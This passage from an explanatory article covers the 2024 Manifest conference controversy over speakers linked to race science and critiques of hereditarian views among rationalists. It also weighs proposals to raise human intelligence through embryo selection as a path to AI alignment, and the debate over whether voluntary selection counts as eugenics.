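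In June 2024 the dispute moved to Manifest, a conference in Berkeley about prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. *The Guardian* reported that the speakers included several people with links to eugenics or race science, among them the political writer Richard Hanania. A year earlier, journalists had revealed that Hanania had written for white supremacist websites under a false name, and he had said that he now found those views repulsive. He also had a connection to the conference's subject, since he had helped run a forecasting tournament. Austin Chen, one of Manifest's organisers, replied that he had invited people with interesting things to say and that he valued an event where people could hear controversial views. Habryka, whose organisation owns the venue, disputed several of the newspaper's claims.

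One attendee wrote anonymously on the Effective Altruism Forum that most of the week had been enjoyable, but also described people who tested how strangers felt about race, often by mentioning an interest in "demographics", before sharing their own views. In the long argument that followed, some members said they would stay away from any event with such speakers, and others said that excluding people for their opinions would damage the community's ability to find the truth. Manifest was neither an AI safety conference nor an official effective altruist event, though many of the same people went. The invitations show that these organisers did not see such a history as a reason to exclude a speaker, though inviting someone doesn't mean agreeing with him.

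David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who writes a blog critical of effective altruism, has documented such episodes in a series called "Human Biodiversity". He quotes the original writings at length and links to them. In the comments on *Human Biodiversity (Part 4)*, which is about Alexander's blog, one reader complained that Thorstad only points out views that fall outside polite opinion and never shows that they are false. Another questioned his example of a charity that pays drug users to be sterilised or use long-term contraception. Thorstad had treated the charity's plan to expand into Haiti as a slide into eugenics, and the reader asked whether family planning charities were suspect for working in Africa. A third reader answered that most people who talk about human biodiversity use it to revive a discredited idea of race for political ends.

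The complaint about missing counterarguments has some force if the question is whether the claims are true. But Thorstad mainly wants to show that influential people made them, and quotations are the right evidence for that. Defenders confuse the issue when they treat any objection to claims about race as a denial that IQ exists or that genes affect it. Together, the documents show that some prominent rationalists took hereditarian claims seriously and that some organisers tolerated people who promote them. They don't show that most members agree, and the reaction to Bostrom's email suggests that many find such claims repellent.

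### Proposals to raise human intelligence

Yudkowsky and Soares have suggested copying minds into computers, while others on LessWrong hope to make people more intelligent through genetics. Those who favour genetics argue that alignment may be too hard for anyone now alive. Thousands of genetic variants affect intelligence, each by a tiny amount, and nobody has more than a fraction of the favourable ones, so they think a person with many more of them might be cleverer than anyone in history. They add that such a person would start out with human feelings and values, which nobody knows how to give an AI.

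Advocates often cite farm chickens, which breeders made about four times as heavy within 50 years. The example shows that selection can push a trait far beyond its old range. It is also a warning, because the heavier chickens often have bad legs and weak hearts.

Parents in the United States can already choose among their embryos by predicted IQ. A clinic creates several embryos by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and a company reads their DNA and gives each a score. If the score explains a share *R*² of the variation in IQ among unrelated people, the best of several embryos should exceed the average one by about:

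gain = *i* × 15 × √(*R*²/2)

Here *i* is how many standard deviations the highest of that many random draws lies above the mean. The division by two accounts for siblings differing less than strangers do.

| Share of variation the score explains | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.8 points | 3.7 points |
| 10% | 3.9 points | 5.2 points |
| 20% | 5.5 points | 7.3 points |

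Published scores have explained roughly 5% to 10% of the variation among people of European descent, and less among others. Some companies say theirs do better. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that one start-up was offering couples a gain of more than six points and charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos. Real gains are probably smaller than those in the table, because the scores are less accurate within families and many embryos never lead to a birth.

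A gain of five IQ points would make little difference to alignment. If a couple's children would otherwise average 100, it would raise each child's chance of an IQ above 145 from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 260, which is about 25 more people above 145 for every 10,000 such children. On titotal's assumptions, the developed world already has about 1.6 million people above 145, and almost none of them work on alignment. Recruiting from that group would be a far better way to bring more people of that ability into the field.

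Advocates therefore hope for much larger changes. Bostrom and Carl Shulman calculated in 2014 that, with far better genetic scores, choosing the best of ten embryos could add about 11 IQ points. They also discussed making eggs and sperm from embryos' cells, so that a laboratory could select over several generations in a few years. Nobody has produced a child this way. Gene editing would be more direct, but it would require hundreds of precise changes, and scientists often know only the relevant region of DNA, not the exact variant. In 2025 doctors treated an American baby's liver disease with a custom-made edit, but it corrected only one known mutation. Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and American law bars regulators from considering applications to do so.

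The greater obstacle is time. A child conceived at the end of 2026 won't turn 25 until the early 2050s, so this plan, like copying minds, depends on a long halt to AI development. More intelligent people might also use their ability to speed up AGI development, like the participant in MIRI's workshops who went to work at OpenAI.

### Whether parental choice is eugenics

Defenders of embryo selection distinguish it from the state's forced sterilisations in the early twentieth century because parents now choose for themselves. In his 2023 apology, Bostrom said that he did not support eugenics as people usually understand the word, and noted that bioethicists sometimes use it so broadly that it covers ordinary genetic screening. Alexander has compared Galton with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, whose warnings about overpopulation helped to inspire mass sterilisation in India in the 1970s. He argues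 that coercion was the crime in both cases, and that people should not forbid voluntary choices just because they are also called eugenics.

The psychologist Diana Fleischman, in *Most people endorse some form of eugenics*, accepts the word "eugenics" and tries to make it less frightening. She describes Patrick and Susan, a German brother and sister who had four children together. Three had severe health problems, and the state took them away and punished the couple. Fleischman argues that anyone who supports laws against incest because of the risk to children already accepts a kind of eugenics. She may be right, but her example involves the coercion that other defenders say they reject.

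Critics doubt that embryo selection would remain a free choice for long, because if most prosperous parents do it, others may feel that they have to. People with disabilities may take this to mean that their lives were a mistake someone should have prevented. High prices would also add to the advantages of families who already have many. Defenders reply that wealthy parents already buy tutors and private schools, and that widening access would be better than a ban.

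Much of this dispute is about what "eugenics" means. Galton would have counted voluntary programmes, since he wanted to encourage some people to have children as well as discourage others. Most people today associate the word with forced sterilisation and murder. It is more useful to ask who decides, for whose benefit, and whether the choice implies that some people are worth less. A couple who screen their embryos for a fatal disease, for example, decide for themselves and for the sake of their child.

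The plan to breed alignment researchers is closer to Galton's aim than ordinary screening is, because its purpose is to change what humanity as a whole can do. Still, it involves no force and need not imply anything about race or worth. It also depends on the children choosing alignment research, and they might prefer another career, as most of the highest scorers in the SMPY studies did.
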